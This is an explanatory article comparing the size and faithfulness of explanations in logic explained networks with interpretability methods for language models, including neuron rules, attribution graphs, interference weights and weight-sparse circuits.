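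Familiarity with the subject may matter too. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, in which 100 students compared models of different sizes. The students found larger models easier to understand when the subject was employment, which the researchers expected them to know about, but preferred smaller models when the subject was contact lenses.

In a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred explanations that listed every attribute and separated the evidence for the prediction from the evidence against it. This is a reason to keep the terms that LENp discards, as long as the explanation labels them as evidence against the prediction.

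A convincing explanation can also do harm. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and others of software that helps doctors make decisions. Very detailed explanations increased trust in the software but led people to rely on it too much. Short or missing explanations prevented this but reduced trust.

### Extra terms and misleading terms

The alien experiments measured speed and correct use, and the rule-pair experiments measured plausibility. None tested the particular faults of LEN rules. Narayanan and colleagues and Lage and colleagues varied the number of lines and the length of the recommendations, not the number of conditions in a single AND. Fürnkranz and colleagues varied the number of conditions but asked only which rule people found more plausible.

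Unneeded terms and misleading ones are likely to cause different problems. The extra condition in the rule for loan applicant 111 probably makes it a little slower to read. The misleading "NOT guarantor" in the rule for applicant 110 could lead the applicant to mistakenly turn down a guarantor.

In a direct test, researchers could give some people the rule for applicant 110 and others the same rule without "NOT guarantor", then ask both groups whether finding a guarantor would hurt the application. They could also ask how convincing the rule was, to see whether people trust the misleading version as much as the correct one.

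## Does the same trade-off appear in large language models?

The same trade-off appears in part in large language models. A complete explanation of one output is far too large to read, so researchers prune it, and summaries over many inputs leave out connections that matter on other inputs. But a language model has no list of named concepts like the modest one a LEN starts from, so researchers first have to find units inside the model that work like concepts, then decide what each one represents. Most of the resulting explanations are graphs of how units influence one another, not logical formulas, so their size isn't comparable to a count of literals.

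### Logical rules over neurons

One method does produce formulas. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, extract class rules from the neurons in any chosen layer of a trained network. For each neuron and class, they search for the activation threshold t with the highest *purity*:

purity(t) = share of the class with activation of at least t + share of other inputs with activation below t

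A purity of 2 means the threshold separates the class perfectly. The neurons with the highest purity become the predicates for the class, and each predicate is true when its neuron reaches the threshold.

As in a LEN, the method then turns each distinct combination of values into a full conjunction and joins the conjunctions with OR. In the paper's example, four predicates take the values 1111, 1110 and 1101. The shorter rule p1 AND p2 AND (p3 OR p4) covers all three combinations. It has the same structure as the loan model, with "p1 AND p2" in place of verified income. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the full rule may include many predicates with little relevance to the model's decisions, so they use a decision tree to shorten it.

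They tested the method on DistilBERT, a small transformer with six layers and 66 million parameters. This version sorts tweets into four emotions. Each conjunction began with 15 literals. After shortening, the rules from the last layer were as follows:

| Emotion | Conjunctions | Average literals per conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 33 | 4.15 |
| Joy | 20 | 4.25 |
| Optimism | 23 | 5.57 |
| Sadness | 38 | 4.92 |

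A person could read any one of these conjunctions, but together they contain about 540 literals.

The rules classified 80.58% of the tweets correctly, and the model 80.59%. Geng and colleagues don't report how often the rules match this model's predictions (fidelity), and similar accuracy doesn't imply high fidelity. The rules and the model each get about 19.4% of the tweets wrong, so if they were wrong about entirely different tweets, they would agree on only 61%. On four small benchmarks with simpler networks, fidelity was between 90.3% and 92.7%.

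The layer also matters. Rules from the first layer were right about only 39% of the tweets. The last layer's success is less surprising because the model makes its decision from that layer's output, so an accurate rule there explains little besides the final step.

Readers can't interpret a condition such as "neuron 298 is above its threshold", so Geng and colleagues mask one word at a time and check whether the condition becomes false. For sadness, this links the last layer to words like "sad", "lost" and "depression". Like LENp's flip test, this method can miss words that can replace one another. When used to classify sadness, the words had an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for an existing dictionary of emotion words. The score of 0.499 still suggests that the words capture only part of what the neurons detect.

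### A graph for one prompt

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how a language model chooses its next token, a word or part of a word. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller research model with 18 layers.

Neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. The team therefore trains new units, called *features*, to reproduce the output of the model's neurons, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest set for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a *replacement model*. For the research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

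To explain a single prompt, the team closes this gap by adding the remaining errors back as fixed corrections and copying the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The outputs then match exactly on that prompt, although the two models may still compute them differently.

The explanation is an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of the edge from one feature to another is

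activation of the first feature × weight between the two

For example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features for their first letters, which lead to features that promote "DAG".

### How much pruning removes

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The pruning algorithm calculates each node's influence on the output along all paths and keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence. It then removes weak edges between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges, and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

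For one short prompt about another acronym, Ameisen and colleagues compared several pruning thresholds:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

*Completeness* measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes. It is not fidelity, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that the graph predicts 70% of the model's answers.

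The team then simplifies the graph further by hand. For example, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the team groups them. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much behaviour these final diagrams explain, because the diagrams often omit necessary but uninteresting parts.

### The opposite fault from a LEN

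Unlike a LEN's local rule, an attribution graph shows only active features, so it can leave out a feature whose inactivity mattered. For example, Haiku has features that promote a "can't answer" response, and features for well-known people and facts suppress them. Haiku answers a question about a famous athlete partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph doesn't show them unless a researcher adds them.

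The graphs also don't explain the attention patterns. When Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature that marks option B as correct, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

Feature labels can also be wrong, a problem that LENs with named concepts avoid. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found the mistake because they could test every two-digit addition. It is impossible to test every relevant input for a feature related to, say, harmful requests.

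*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) later found that a model's own neurons can describe its behaviour with as few active units as learned features can. Tracing neurons directly would avoid the errors that a replacement model introduces, but someone would still have to label the neurons.

### From one prompt to all prompts

The weights between features could in principle give a global explanation, because part of each connection is the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found most of these global connections hard to understand. One reason is *interference*. Millions of features share a much smaller number of dimensions, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them.

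Giving more weight to pairs of features that are often active together removes many of these meaningless connections. But it also hides real ones, because two features are never active together if one always switches the other off.

Combining the graphs of many prompts is difficult too. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Unlike the local rules for a class in a LEN, then, the graphs for prompts with the same answer may not use a common set of features. The global approach worked better on the narrow subject of two-digit addition, where most connections among the features involved made sense.

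A follow-up from Anthropic, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measures the problem in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. Writing out all the connections between its tokens, positions, features and outputs gives about 331 million weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats (a unit of prediction error), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. Pruning therefore removes much of the noise, but the global description would still be long. The remaining 15% would be about 50 million weights, 17 times the original model's parameter count.

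### Small circuits for a whole task

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the training instead. They set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* points out that this weight sparsity rules out interference weights.

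Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest *circuit*, or part of the model, that could perform each of 20 simple Python tasks. This also requires pruning. They chose which nodes to keep with an algorithm that balances task errors against circuit size, and fixed all other nodes at their average activation. At the same level of performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with similar overall ability.

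One task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

In a summary of the same title, Leo Gao (2025) calls such circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent". Like a LEN's class rule, each circuit covers many inputs, but only for one task. The string circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections that its main components have to the rest of the network. Another circuit, which closes nested lists, has only 4 edges, but its components have 283 connections. A description of a circuit for one task therefore omits most of what its components may do elsewhere.

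The circuits can still lead to new findings. The circuit for nested lists estimates the depth of nesting by averaging over the preceding text, which suggests that a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

When a model's size is fixed, making it sparser by setting more weights to zero shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. A larger model can improve both, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models to reach the level of the most capable systems.

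### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) largely reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, but showed that pruning can find a circuit the model doesn't use. In one test, the circuit had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", as in "when Leo ran, is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this nonsense task correctly more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

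Another task used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In every example used for pruning, one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. Only matching the first name works when both names have the same gender. On such sentences, the full model gave the right word an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero. Merging local rules can fail in the same way if the data contain no applicant who would expose the mistake.

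Drori set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used their average activations, so the results may not apply fully to the original circuits. Drori chose zero because it made the circuits smaller, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 nodes.

### Describing one weight across all text

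Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing a task. They remove one weight at a time, find the places in ordinary text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short condition for those places. The condition passes if it accounts for at least 75% of the weight's effect without covering more than half of the text. They then repeat the test on ten new samples:

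| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model by Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model by Drori | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model with the same design as Drori's | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison, since they have the same design and training text. Sparsity clearly helps, but even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable short description. Some of these weights may have a simple role that the test can't express, because its conditions mostly concern a few neighbouring tokens.

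Even a successful description can leave out much of how a neuron works. One neuron in the model by Gao and colleagues responds mainly to numbers, so "detects digits" seems a reasonable label, but it omits that different incoming weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits.
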